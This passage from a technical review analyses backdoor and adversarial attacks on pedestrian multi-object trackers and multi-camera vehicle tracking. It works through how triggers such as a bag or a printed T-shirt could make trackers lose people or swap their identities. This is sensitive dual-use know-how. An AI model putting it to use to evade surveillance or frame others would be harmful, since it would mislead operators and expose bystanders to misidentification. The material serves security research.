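| 5 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.44 |

After five frames, the distance falls below 0.4 and the first pass can accept the triggered Ana again. For a short time, the track matches her with or without the bag in view. After eleven frames, about a third of a second of ordinary video, it no longer matches her clean appearance.

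This does no harm while the camera can see her, because the tracker would match her by box overlap after a second sudden change too. But if she walks behind a pillar and comes out with the bag hidden, the predicted box may have drifted away from her and her clean embedding no longer matches the track, so the tracker gives her a new number. If the bag is visible when she comes out, the tracker should match her to her old track. If Cem, who has a similar bag, comes out first, he could receive Ana's number.

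The JDE paper describes a single matching pass with no overlap pass after it, so the sudden change could make Ana lose her number within two frames. Whether it does depends on how much weight the operator gives to motion in that pass.

### Two people and their total cost

Suppose Ana and Ben are walking close together, each inside the other's gate. Track A holds Ana's clean embedding and track B holds Ben's. Ana has a trigger that makes her embedding resemble Ben's. In the second row of the table, Ben also has a trigger, which makes his embedding resemble Ana's.

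| Triggered | A to Ana | A to Ben | B to Ana | B to Ben | Correct pairing | Swapped pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Ana and Ben | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.30 |

When only Ana has a trigger, she matches Ben's track well but doesn't take his number. The Hungarian algorithm picks the pairing with the lowest total distance. Ana and Ben match Ana's track equally badly, and Ben matches his own track slightly better than Ana does, so the correct pairing has the lower total, by 0.05. Ana's distance to her own track is 0.70, which is above the threshold, so the first pass links only Ben. Box overlap then restores Ana's number.

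But the margin is small. If Ben turned round and his distance to his own track rose from 0.10 to 0.20, the swapped pairing would have the lower total distance, 0.85 against 0.90, and Ana would take Ben's number. Ben would get hers only if his box overlapped the predicted box of her track by at least half. Otherwise he would start a new track.

When both have triggers, the tracker chooses the swapped pairing by a wide margin. Each link in that pairing has a matching cost of 0.15, so the first pass accepts both and the tracker never uses the overlap.

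Even this swap may not last. Track A now follows Ben, but his triggered embedding resembles Ana's, so the track's running average of appearance hardly changes. If both triggers go out of sight while Ana and Ben are still close together, the correct pairing has the lower matching cost again and the tracker swaps the numbers back. If they have walked apart by then, the gate rules out the correct pairing. Box overlap keeps each track on the wrong person, and its running average gradually shifts to that person's appearance.

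The double trigger would be difficult to plant because it needs two forced matches in opposite directions, between two people who are probably both missing from the training data. Face recognition experiments by Le Roux and colleagues suggest that a shared trigger that only makes its wearers resemble each other is much easier to plant.

Such a trigger could cause identity swaps by chance. Suppose Ana and Ben both carry the bag, and their clean embeddings and the triggered embedding all have a similarity of 0.2 to one another. Overlap preserves both track numbers at first, but after eleven frames the similarity between the two tracks' stored vectors has risen to 0.88. If Ana and Ben then cross paths, the tracker has little except motion to tell them apart.

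### What an identity swap requires

Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, state the main condition for two people to exchange numbers. With $d$ for the cost of a link, it is

$$d(\text{Ana},B) + d(\text{Ben},A) < d(\text{Ana},A) + d(\text{Ben},B).$$

They apply it to distances between boxes, but it holds for any cost that a tracker adds up in this way, provided nobody else nearby is a better match for either track. In FairMOT's first pass, both wrong links must also be inside the gate and cost less than 0.4. Ana and Ben therefore have to be near each other, and each must resemble the other's track, so making Ana resemble Ben is not enough.

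One trigger can be enough for a partial success if the camera can't see Ben. Suppose Ana, whose trigger makes her resemble Ben, walks between him and the camera, and the detector loses him. The tracker now has one detection for two tracks. The detection's matching distance is 0.70 to Ana's track and 0.15 to Ben's, so the tracker gives Ana Ben's number and leaves her own track unmatched.

When Ben reappears, his old track has followed Ana, and he may be outside its gate. If he is inside, he might regain his number, but each frame of occlusion has moved the track's stored embedding away from his and towards Ana's triggered one. If he can't regain it, he gets Ana's old number only if his box overlaps the predicted box of her track. Otherwise, he gets a new number. Occlusion thus lets Ana take Ben's number with a single trigger, but a full exchange still depends on where they both are when he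 reappears.

### Attacks on trackers without a backdoor

Several research groups have attacked association in unmodified trackers. Most of these attacks require the attacker to know the network and compute new pixel changes for each frame, which a pedestrian with a bag can't do. Their results are still useful here because they show how much error in appearance or position a tracker can tolerate.

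Simply hiding someone from the detector is inefficient, since the tracker keeps a lost track for about a second. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), as cited by Wang, Man and colleagues, estimates that such an attack must succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames to affect tracking. The 2019 paper proposes a more efficient attack that erases the true box and creates a false one slightly to the side. The motion filter then estimates the wrong speed and direction, and the track drifts off its object.

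*F&F Attack* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2023) erased each true detection and put four false ones around it. The tracker gives one false detection the person's old identity number and starts new tracks for the others. When the attack stops, any of these tracks can be matched to the real person. On the pedestrian datasets MOT17 and MOT20, altering one frame changed the identity numbers of 74% to 75% of people tracked by CenterTrack. Altering three frames changed 78% to 89% in SORT and ByteTrack, two trackers that rely on position.

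On FairMOT, the same kind of attack succeeded only 4.65% of the time. Zhou, Ye and colleagues attribute this to the running average. When they lowered its weight on the old embedding from the default of 0.9 to 0.5, the success rate rose to 58.25%. After three frames, the old embedding has a weight of 0.73 at the default setting and 0.13 at the lower one. The success rate also rose, to 51.14%, when they kept the default and made the embeddings of the false detections resemble the real person's.

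The running average therefore defends well against an attack that lasts three frames. It would do much less against a backdoor, because a pedestrian can keep a trigger such as a bag in view for hundreds of frames, and the average then preserves the false embedding instead of the true one.

The attack in *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to the case with two triggers. It alters the frame when two people overlap. One part of its loss makes each person's embedding resemble the other's track, and another moves each person's heatmap peak towards the other's predicted position. The table gives the results for FairMOT when the attack alters at most 20 frames.

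| Dataset | Success | Average frames altered | Success with embeddings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2DMOT15 | 93.28% | 4.25 | 92.8% |
| MOT17 | 91.03% | 4.74 | 81.2% |
| MOT20 | 96.46% | 3.94 | 84.8% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of over 95%, but FairMOT reached that rate only on MOT20, the most crowded dataset. The attack counts as successful whenever a person's detections no longer belong to the original track, so the figures include people who got a new track number without exchanging numbers with anyone. The attack needs a second person whose box overlaps the first by more than 0.2, and about 80% of people met this condition in most scenes.

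The last column is the most relevant to a backdoor in the embedding output. Changing embeddings alone worked for most people when up to 20 frames could be altered, but for only about 9% to 11% when one frame was altered. The attackers could also tailor the changes to both people in each frame, whereas a fixed trigger would have to produce the right embeddings without such adjustments. Changing the detections alone worked at least as well as changing the embeddings on all three datasets. Lin and colleagues conclude that FairMOT's embeddings do not distinguish people well when their boxes are close together.

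*BankTweak* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) altered only appearance, not positions. It attacked trackers that store a bank of each person's past embeddings, whereas JDE and FairMOT keep one running average per person. In the first altered frame, the attacker gives two people embeddings unlike anything in their banks. The tracker still matches them to their tracks by box overlap, so the false embeddings enter the banks, as Ana's did when she was alone. In two more frames, the attacker plants an embedding of each person in the other's bank. In the last two frames, the attacker alters one person at a time so that the swapped pairing has the lower matching cost, and the wrong identity numbers persist after the attack ends.

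Altering five frames lowered Deep SORT's IDF1 on MOT17 from 79.78% to 58.01%, and lowered StrongSORT's and MOTDT's by about 14 points each. FairMOT bases its association method on MOTDT's, but the attack might work less well on FairMOT because a running average blends the planted embeddings with the true ones.

Shin and colleagues report that their attack, BankTweak, was up to 11.8 times as effective as earlier ones. The figure comes from a test with the motion gate opened to its maximum, in which BankTweak lowered IDF1 by 13.57 points and the attack by Zhou, Ye and colleagues lowered it by 1.15. A wider gate protects against attacks that shift boxes while reducing ordinary accuracy only slightly, but it made BankTweak stronger. A wider gate would probably also help a backdoor in the embeddings, because Ana and Ben could then exchange numbers from farther apart.

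In AdvTraj, an attack by Wang, Man and colleagues, the attacker misleads the motion filter by how they walk, without altering the video. For example, they may hurry up behind the target and stop abruptly. The filter predicts that the attacker will continue forward to about where the target is, which makes the tracker more likely to match each person to the other's track.

In simulation, with exact boxes and computed paths, the attack always worked on SORT and transferred to five other trackers in 45% to 93% of attempts. People following simple walking rules succeeded at most 45% of the time against these six trackers, even though an identity transfer in only one direction counted as success. Some of these successes would have happened without an attack, since the trackers assigned wrong identity numbers up to 20% of the time when two similarly dressed people crossed paths normally.

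Clothing made a clear difference for trackers that use embeddings. In one scene, filmed from a moving car with people walking alongside, attacks on Deep OC-SORT succeeded 45% of the time when the two walkers wore similar outfits and 20% when they wore different ones. The success rate fell from 20% to zero for BoT-SORT and from 15% to zero for StrongSORT. The samples are small, at 40 attacks per scene. A trigger that gave two differently dressed people similar embeddings could plausibly remove the protection that different clothing provides, without making either of them resemble a particular person.

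Newer trackers often have no separate association step. They carry a learned vector for each person, called a track query, from frame to frame and update it during detection. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked five such trackers in two ways. One attack creates false tracks until they use up the fixed number of queries, so the tracker drops real people. The other makes each query differ from its previous state and shrinks it towards zero, so the tracker loses the identity of the person it was following. HOTA fell by up to about 30 points, and identity switches increased more than tenfold. The researchers also optimised the attacks for acoustic and electromagnetic interference with the camera, but only in simulation.

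JDE and FairMOT have no fixed number of queries for an attack to use up. Bouzidi and colleagues also argue that trackers with a separate association step recover more easily because they match each frame independently. This is only partly true of JDE and FairMOT, since their running average of embeddings carries a false embedding into later matches.

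## Backdoor experiments on multi-object trackers

Two studies have planted backdoors in multi-object trackers by poisoning the training data, and both targeted the boxes rather than the identity labels. Both attacks could make objects disappear from tracking, and one could also change the size of an object's box. Neither abstract mentions trying to make a tracker mistake one person for another.

Both studies grew out of work on single-object trackers, which follow one object that the user marks in the first frame. *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (Li et al., 2022) and *BadTrack* (Huang, Yu et al., 2023) are examples of this work. It has concentrated on making the tracker lose the object or misplace its box, perhaps because a single-object tracker has no identity numbers to mix up.

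### Triggers that weaken a network's features

In *Towards invisible backdoor attacks on multi-object tracking via suppressed feature learning*, Zhang and Lang (2026) assume an attacker who poisons a small part of a video dataset and has no other influence on training. A detector turns each frame into feature maps, grids of numbers that respond to shapes such as heads and legs at several scales. Zhang and Lang optimise their trigger, which differs from image to image, to suppress these maps. Once the tracker has learned the backdoor, it fails to track objects with the trigger.

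The abstract doesn't explain why weak features help, but Gao and colleagues' attack on image retrieval suggests a reason. The attack disturbed the target's own features so that the network had to rely on the trigger. Similarly, if a trigger hides most of a person's recognizable features, the network may learn more readily that a picture with this trigger contains nobody.

Such a trigger might also hide Ana from a tracker without a backdoor, by weakening the features that every detector uses. Gao and colleagues found this effect in their own attack. An experiment can separate it from the backdoor's effect only by also running the triggered videos through a clean tracker, and no such comparison appears in the abstract.

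Zhang and Lang choose which frames to poison by analysing the motion between them. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical. At 30 frames per second, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second moves five centimetres between frames, so the network would learn little more from two poisoned neighbours than from one. Choosing frames by motion could give the attacker more varied examples for the same number of altered frames, though the abstract doesn't specify the selection rule.

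The attack "significantly degrades the performance" of trackers with a separate detector and of trackers that detect and track jointly. The abstract gives no scores or poisoning rates and names no trackers or datasets, so it is unclear whether the attack was tested on JDE or FairMOT. The label "joint" also covers trackers such as CenterTrack, which link people by predicted movement and compute no re-ID embedding. The attack's success against both kinds of tracker is unsurprising, because neither kind can follow a person it fails to detect.

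Because the trigger depends on the image, an attacker would probably have to edit the video after the camera records it, as with Sun and colleagues' invisible codes.

### Two triggers in one tracker

*Towards Robust Dual-Trigger Physical Backdoor Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking* describes an attack that a pedestrian might be able to use. The attacker puts two triggers into a few video frames without knowing how the victim will train the tracker. One trigger makes an object disappear, and the other resizes its box. *Poison-Only and Targeted Backdoor Attack Against Visual Object Tracking* (2025) earlier produced a similar resizing effect in single-object trackers, making them draw boxes too large or too small.

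Two triggers in the same network can interfere with each other. A disappearance trigger makes the detector output no box, while a resizing trigger makes it output a box of the wrong size. If the network confuses the two, it may output no box for a person with the resizing trigger. The researchers therefore optimise both trigger patterns with a contrastive loss. Like triplet loss, it generally moves some features together and others apart, and here it should make the network respond differently to the two triggers.

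The optimisation also applies various transformations to the triggers to imitate physical conditions, in which a printed pattern might appear tilted, blurred or badly lit. According to the abstract, the attacks significantly degraded state-of-the-art trackers in digital and physical tests. The abstract gives no scores and doesn't name the trackers or describe the physical tests, so readers can't compare the attack with the purple bag or judge how far from the camera it worked. Because they are optimised, the triggers may also be more conspicuous than an ordinary bag.

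### How a missing or resized box changes the identity number

Suppose FairMOT is tracking Ana when a disappearance trigger on her coat comes into view. The detector stops finding her, so her track has no detection to match. FairMOT updates a track's stored embedding only after a match, so the embedding still describes her appearance without the trigger. FairMOT keeps a lost track for 30 frames. If the trigger goes out of view after 20 frames, Ana can get her old ID back, provided she is close to where the motion filter expects her. If it stays in view for 40 frames, the old track is deleted and she gets a new ID when she is detected again. If the trigger is visible from the moment she enters the scene, she has no ID until it is hidden.

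Resizing a box changes how much it overlaps the predicted one. If a trigger shrinks Ana's box to 70% of its height and width around the same centre, the overlap falls to 0.7², or 0.49, just below the 0.5 that FairMOT's overlap pass requires. The appearance pass might still match her, because FairMOT reads the embedding at the centre of the box, which hasn't moved. But the motion filter also predicts the height of her box, and a fall of 30% in one frame would probably put the pair outside the gate. She would then start a new track with a new number.

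The tracker keeps the person's number while the box stays small, because each small box overlaps the one before it. When the trigger goes out of view, the box jumps back to full size and the tracker may change the number again. A resizing trigger therefore disrupts identity mainly when it appears or disappears, and someone who shows it throughout may keep one number with a wrongly sized box.

In a tracker with a separate re-ID network, resizing a bounding box can also damage the embedding. A box that is too small cuts off the person's head and feet, so the re-ID network may produce an unusual embedding even though nobody has tampered with the network itself.

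Zhou, Ye and colleagues note that an earlier attack, which used shifted boxes to mislead the motion filter, performed poorly on trackers without a Kalman filter. A resizing trigger that also moves the box's centre might have the same weakness.

These effects change the usual scores in quite different ways. In the invented examples below, Ana is in view for 100 frames, nobody else appears, and the tracker's only errors are those the trigger causes. Benchmarks normally count a box as correct only if it overlaps the true box by at least half.

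| Effect of the trigger | Missed boxes | False boxes | Numbers given to Ana | MOTA | IDF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Box missing in frames 31 to 70 | 40 | 0 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Box missing throughout | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Box shrunk to 70% throughout | 100 | 100 | 1 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

The shrunken box has the worst MOTA because every frame counts as both a missed person and a false detection, even though the tracker followed Ana throughout under a single ID number. A large fall in these scores would therefore not show that a backdoor had made the tracker confuse identities. The abstracts report only that performance fell, without separating detection errors from association errors.

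Bouzidi and colleagues attacked trackers that had no backdoor and reported association scores separately from HOTA, which combines detection and association. Their simulated physical interference lowered the association score of MOTR, a tracker that uses track queries, by 36 points, but its HOTA by only 19.

Losing a number is also a much weaker result than a forced match. A forced match would add Ana's detections to Ben's record, but here her old record only stops. When she reappears under a new number, her embedding is still her own, so software that compares the two tracks by appearance could join them.

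A disappearance trigger can occasionally cause the tracker to give Ana's number to someone else. If the detector misses her just as a stranger steps into her predicted position, the stranger's box may overlap her predicted box enough for the tracker to assign it to her track. But the attacker can't choose which stranger gets her number.

Changing an object's identity number can still do harm. Wang, Man and colleagues warn that linking objects to the wrong numbers can lead to wrong predictions of where the objects will go. A car that estimates a pedestrian's path from past positions has to start again when the pedestrian gets a new number.

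### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

The best measurements of a disappearance backdoor come from experiments on detectors alone. For *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) bought blue T-shirts with a cartoon bear on the front for about $3.50 each. They filmed three volunteers and drew boxes around everyone except the person in the blue shirt. They also drew boxes around people in black or yellow shirts with the same bear, so the network had to learn the combination of colour and logo.

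The researchers added 502 of these pictures, about 3% of the total, to a standard training set of some 14,000, along with 50 more taken in poor light or from farther away. They then tested the detectors on 17 short videos with wearers who weren't in the training pictures. The averages below exclude one video in which everyone walked away from the camera with the logo hidden. For detectors, mAP measures how well they find and label objects, here averaged over 20 kinds of object. ASR is the share of frames in which the detector failed to find the wearer. All figures are percentages.

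| Detector | Attacker's control | mAP, clean network | mAP, backdoored | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Data only | 86.19 | 86.14 | 97.88 |
| YOLOv4 | Data only | 85.15 | 86.29 | 98.64 |
| CenterNet | Data only | 76.50 | 76.53 | 98.95 |
| Faster R-CNN | Data only | Not reported | Not reported | 14.26 |
| Faster R-CNN | Data and training | 79.81 | 79.78 | 94.00 |

A buyer who tested the first three detectors on ordinary pictures would notice nothing wrong. The attack also worked in two crowded indoor videos where the bystanders didn't know about the experiment. All three detectors missed the wearer in every frame, even though the wearer was less than four metres away and almost facing the camera.

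Faster R-CNN resisted the poisoned data because it works in two stages. The first stage proposes regions that might contain an object, and it is trained on a random sample of background regions. An unboxed person counts as background, so training often skips the wearer whom the attacker wants the network to ignore. Ma and colleagues overcame this by changing the loss and forcing the network to use the wearer as a background example. Both changes require control over training.

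JDE and FairMOT probably lack this protection because both find people in a single pass, like the three detectors that failed. JDE uses anchors like YOLOv3, while FairMOT is anchor-free like CenterNet. The T-shirt results are therefore good evidence that poisoned data could cause either tracker's detection output to omit a person, though Ma and colleagues tested no tracker.

#### From missed frames to a lost track

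A high ASR doesn't necessarily mean a lost track, because the ASR doesn't depend on which frames the detector misses. Suppose a detector misses Ana in 270 of 300 frames. If it finds her only in the last 30, the tracker loses her for the first 270 and then gives her a new ID. If it finds her in every tenth frame, FairMOT can reconnect her each time, and she may keep the same ID throughout.

Jia, Lu and colleagues thought an attack needed a 98% success rate to affect tracking, which can serve as a rough standard. Attacks on YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet each reached an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 98% in 13 of the 16 videos. Most of those scores were 100%, which leaves the tracker no detections to link in the relevant frames.

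But the ASR seems to leave out frames in which the wearer's back is turned. CenterNet's ASR is 100% even in a video where the wearer turns a full circle, yet Ma and colleagues cite that video as an example of the detectors finding the wearer whenever the bear is out of sight. A tracker would use those frames. In the video with everyone's back to the camera, the detector missed the wearer in only 5 of 661 frames. Someone who turned round in front of the camera would gain a track, lose it and later start another, and an operator might well notice this.

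The scoring also counts a box as a miss when it overlaps the true box by less than half. A tracker could still follow such a box, as it could follow Ana's shrunken one. The paper doesn't report how many of the successes came from such boxes.

Distance and lighting mattered most. Without the 50 extra pictures, YOLOv3's average ASR fell from 97.88% to 85.88%, and it was only 58.17% in a video with people up to ten metres away. Many surveillance cameras film people from farther away, and their images may be worse than those from the phone used in these tests.

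The trigger was fairly specific. When people wore blue shirts with three other designs, the detector missed them in 0.42%, 14.5% and 0% of frames. Ma and colleagues think the 14.5% rate would fall if the training data included correctly boxed images of people in blue shirts with other designs. An attacker could thus reduce accidental activations, but would have to prepare more pictures.

Retraining weakened the backdoor without removing it. Ma and colleagues retrained the backdoored CenterNet to also recognise elephants and stop signs, as a user of downloaded weights might. Average ASR fell from 98.95% to 78.54%, with a low of 52.56% for a single video. Developers often build a tracker on a pretrained detector, so some of the backdoor could survive into the tracker. It might not still break tracks, because at 78% ASR a tracker might often recover the people it loses, depending on how the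 remaining detections are spread.

### No published backdoor for a tracker's embeddings

No published experiment appears to have used a backdoor to target the embedding output of a joint tracker. Sun and colleagues evaluated both DT-IBA and *DiffPhysBA* on ranked searches, in which no motion filter or box overlap can correct a false match. *BankTweak* attacked the appearance features inside trackers, but without poisoning.

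To test whether a bag could serve as a trigger that makes JDE or FairMOT swap two people's track IDs, researchers would have to change the identity labels of people carrying the bag and leave their boxes correct. The detector should then find these people as reliably as before, and any extra identity switches would come from the embeddings. Researchers would also have to run a clean tracker on the same videos, because people with similar bags are easier to confuse even without a backdoor. The effect would probably be largest in crowded scenes; Bouzidi and colleagues' interference did more damage in the denser of their two datasets.

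Person-search models are another untested target. These models detect people in whole photographs and compute an embedding for each person, so a user can search for someone without cropping the pictures first. They have much the same two outputs as a joint tracker but no association step. A false embedding would directly affect the ranked search results, so a backdoor that FairMOT's overlap pass would largely correct could succeed in a person-search model.

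## Vehicles and tracking across several cameras

Within one camera's view, box overlap can correct for a false embedding. Once a person leaves that view, the tracker has no nearby box to compare, so tracking across cameras depends much more on appearance. *Towards Effective Multi-Moving-Camera Tracking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tracks pedestrians filmed from several moving cars and reuses FairMOT's embeddings to match them between cars. A backdoor in those embeddings could do little harm within each video and still cause wrong matches between videos.

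### Joining tracklets

These systems link tracklets instead of single pictures. Lin, Lockyer and colleagues (2025), in *Edge Assisted Multi-Camera Vehicle Tracking Framework for Real-Time and Scalable Deployment*, describe a vehicle system, EASE-MCVT, that is on trial in several European cities. It works as follows:

1. A small computer at each camera detects vehicles and links the detections into tracklets with ByteTrack, which ignores appearance.
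2. When a tracklet ends, a re-ID network computes an embedding for each frame, or for a regular sample of frames if the tracklet is long. The computer averages these embeddings, giving more weight to confident detections.
3. A central server rejoins broken tracklets from the same camera if they are close in time, position and appearance.
4. For each pair of neighbouring cameras, the server computes the cost of linking each tracklet on one to each tracklet on the other.
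5. It accepts the cheapest links first, allows each tracklet one partner on the other camera, and rejects links above a cut-off. Linked tracklets share one identity.

The cost in step 4 is

$$\mathrm{Cost} = \delta\,\bigl[1-\cos(\mathbf{e}_1,\mathbf{e}_2)\bigr] - \epsilon\,\hat{p}(\Delta t),$$

where $\mathbf{e}_1$ and $\mathbf{e}_2$ are the averaged embeddings, $\hat{p}(\Delta t)$ is high for common travel times between the two cameras, and $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ are weights. A backdoor in the re-ID network can't affect step 1, but it can affect everything after that.

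### How long the trigger must be visible

Suppose a camera films Ana for 100 frames. Her clean embedding is $\mathbf{a}$, and the trigger changes it to $\mathbf{t}$, which is also Ben's clean embedding. Both vectors have length one and they are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. If the trigger is visible in $n$ frames, the average points in the direction of $(100-n)\,\mathbf{a} + n\,\mathbf{t}$, and its similarity to Ana is

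$$\frac{100-n}{\sqrt{(100-n)^2+n^2}}.$$

| Frames with the trigger | Similarity to Ana | Similarity to Ben | Outcome with a cut-off of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.24 | Matches Ana |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Can match either |
| 80 | 0.24 | 0.97 | Matches Ben |

The average moves to the false identity when the trigger is visible for more than half of the tracklet. When the trigger is visible in between 43 and 57 frames, the average passes the cut-off for both people. The example favours the attacker by placing triggered pictures exactly where Ben's are. If the triggered pictures formed a separate cluster, as triggered faces did for Le Roux and colleagues, the 80-frame tracklet would match neither Ana nor Ben.

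The halfway point depends on how the embeddings are averaged. In EASE-MCVT, if frames with the trigger had a detection confidence of 0.9 and the others 0.6, 40 triggered frames would balance the remaining 60. The tracker in *Multiple Object Tracking from appearance by hierarchically clustering tracklets* (2022) takes the median of each embedding coordinate instead of the mean. In this example, the median would stay at $\mathbf{a}$ for up to 49 triggered frames and jump to $\mathbf{t}$ at 51, leaving almost no range in which the tracklet resembles both people.

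When the trigger appears can matter more than how long it appears. Zhang, Wang and colleagues average only the latest 30 frames of a tracklet. If Ana shows the trigger in her last 20 frames, it fills two thirds of that window, and her similarity to Ben is 0.89. If she shows it in her first 80 frames and then hides it, her similarity to herself is 0.89.

The baseline systems in *CityFlow* compare only three pictures from each tracklet, so chance affects how many of them show the trigger. If software picked three of Ana's frames at random, a trigger visible in 20 frames would appear in at least two of the three about 10% of the time.

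### Limits on time and place

Many cars look alike, so vehicle systems also use the road layout. Hsu, Wang and Hwang (2020), in *Traffic-Aware Multi-Camera Tracking of Vehicles Based on ReID and Camera Link Model*, mark zones where vehicles enter and leave each camera's view, and allow a match only if the travel time between two zones is plausible. They also reject matches that would change the order of the cars, since traffic usually reaches the next camera in much the same order. In their tests on the CityFlow dataset, the zones and travel times raised IDF1 from 52.4% to 70.6%.

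The same kind of limit can block a forced match. Suppose people take two to four minutes to walk from camera 1 to camera 2, and Ana passes camera 1 at 9:00 with a trigger that makes her resemble Ben. The system compares her only with people who reach camera 2 between 9:02 and 9:04. If Ben is at home, it can't match her to him, however similar their embeddings are. The attacker therefore has to know roughly where the target will be. *Online 3D Multi-Camera Perception through Robust 2D Tracking and Depth-based Late Aggregation* (2025) describes a system that limits matches by place alone, reconnecting a lost track only to detections within a set radius.

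Such limits don't stop evasion, because they only remove candidates. If Ana reaches camera 2 at 9:03 without the trigger, she is inside the time window, but her embedding is too far from the one stored at camera 1, so she gets a new identity. There are two partial exceptions. A system with no cut-off would still match her if she were the only person in the window. In EASE-MCVT, a common travel time lowers the matching cost, which could restore a link that narrowly failed on appearance, but it would lower the cost of a false link to Ben just as much if he arrived at 9:03.

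The pedestrian tracker in *Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking by Hierarchical Clustering* lacks these limits and merges tracks mainly by re-ID distance, so it would probably be more vulnerable to forced matches.

A backdoor might also distort the limits themselves. *City-Scale Multi-Camera Vehicle Tracking System with Improved Self-Supervised Camera Link Model* (Lin, Lockyer and Zhang, 2024) describes software that learns zones and travel times without human labels. It first matches tracklets by appearance alone, then estimates travel times from those matches. If vehicles with a shared trigger matched each other at this stage, their false travel times would enter the estimate. A few such vehicles would probably have little effect, since the software favors pairs of zones with many matches and consistent times. On CityFlow, the learned place limits raised IDF1 from 48.5% to 57.3%, and the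 time limits raised it to 61.1%. Hand-drawn limits don't depend on embeddings. The paper lists four earlier systems with hand-drawn limits on both time and place that scored 78% to 85%, though those systems also differ from its own in other ways.

### How one link merges two histories

Suppose Ana passes cameras 1, 2 and 3 and leaves the station by a side door. Ben comes in by another door near camera 4, then passes cameras 5 and 6. Each camera films 100 frames of whoever passes. Ana's trigger is visible in half of her frames at camera 3, so her tracklet there has a similarity of 0.71 to both her own tracklet on camera 2 and Ben's on camera 4. If Ben reaches camera 4 at a plausible time, the system accepts both links and gives all six tracklets the same identity. An operator who looks up Ben will then also find Ana's route past cameras 1, 2 and 3.

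This merge lowers IDF1 from 1.00 to 0.50, because half of the 600 detections are assigned to the wrong person. If the trigger is visible in 80 frames at camera 3, the link back to Ana's earlier tracklets fails and only that one tracklet joins Ben's history, so IDF1 is 0.83. A trigger that works half the time can therefore lower IDF1 more than one that works nearly all the time.

One-to-one matching gives some protection. If Ben had also passed camera 3, his clean tracklet there would match his tracklet on camera 4 better than Ana's did, and Ana's would go unmatched.

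Comparing whole groups of tracklets would help too. Hsu and colleagues first define the problem as finding the best overall grouping, where if tracklet $i$ matches $j$ and $j$ matches $k$, $i$ must match $k$. An exact solution would count every pair in a group, including the six pairs that join Ana's two clean tracklets to Ben's three, and would probably keep the two people apart. Their system instead saves computing time by merging the closest pairs first, without weighing the poor matches that each merge brings into the group.

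Such mistakes may be hard to undo. EASE-MCVT writes its links to a database, where they extend existing records. Lin, Lockyer and colleagues set strict thresholds for when the system rejoins tracklets from one camera, because a wrong merge "irreversibly corrupts the identity history", while a missed one does less harm.

### Why vehicles differ from people

*CityFlow* names two main difficulties of vehicle re-ID. Different vehicles can look too similar, such as the hundreds of white vans of the same model that a city can have, and one vehicle can look too different from different sides, such as the front and back. However, a car has a rigid shape and keeps its colour from day to day, while a person may change coats.

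Number plates would identify the car in most doubtful cases, but *CityFlow* blurs them to protect drivers' privacy. A network trained on such pictures has to tell otherwise identical cars apart by small details, such as a dent, a roof rack or a sticker in the rear window. An attacker could use the same details as triggers, and none would look odd on a road.

Three datasets recur in this research.

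| Dataset | Vehicles | Images or boxes | Training part | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeRi-776 | 776 | About 49,400 | 576 vehicles, about 37,800 images | Many angles, 20 cameras |
| VehicleID | 26,267 | 221,763 | 13,134 vehicles, 110,178 images | Mainly fronts and backs |
| CityFlow | 666 | 229,680 | Re-ID subset: 333 vehicles, 36,935 images | Video from 40 cameras at 10 junctions |

The sizes of the first two datasets come mostly from *Discriminative Feature and Dictionary Learning with Part-aware Model for Vehicle Re-identification* (2020). According to *Discriminative-Region Attention and Orthogonal-View Generation Model for Vehicle Re-Identification* (2022), VehicleID's two opposite views make both difficulties severe. Of the three datasets, only CityFlow is suitable for testing how a backdoor affects tracklet linking, because the other two don't include the original video.

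High scores on VeRi-776 may overstate how well vehicle re-ID works. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep-Learning-based Vehicle Re-Identification* (2024), the cameras recorded the dataset within one hour, in an area of one square kilometre. In 2019, one of the best vehicle methods had an mAP of 67.6% on VeRi-776, but no method tested on CityFlow's re-ID subset exceeded 32.0%. Most of the failures came from changes in viewpoint.

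### Attacks on vehicle re-ID

No published study appears to have planted a backdoor in a vehicle re-ID network or poisoned its training data. The closest evidence comes from work on adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Attacks on Vehicle Re-Identification*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2021) altered pictures from VeRi-776 to change the distance between their embeddings and those of reference pictures. They compared several attacks and proposed a new one, the Average Furthest-Negative Attack, whose name suggests that it moves a picture towards the average of the different vehicles farthest from it. They report better results in less time, but their abstract gives no scores. The experiment supports the conclusion that small changes to a picture can disrupt a vehicle network's embeddings, but not that poisoned data would teach such a network to respond to a trigger such as a roof rack.

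In *advPattern*, a physical attack on person re-identification, clothing printed to help the wearer evade matching reduced rank-1 accuracy from 87.9% to 27.1%. Clothing printed to impersonate a chosen person made the wearer match that person at rank 1 in 47.1% of searches. The pattern had to work from several camera angles, which would be harder on a car. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024), a study of networks that estimate distance, notes that a flat patch on one part of a vehicle fails from other angles and distances.

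### What should carry over from people

The basic mechanism should work on vehicles, because Hsu and colleagues train their network with the same two losses that engineers commonly use for person re-identification. Vehicles with the same trigger would therefore probably match each other, and evasion should be possible.

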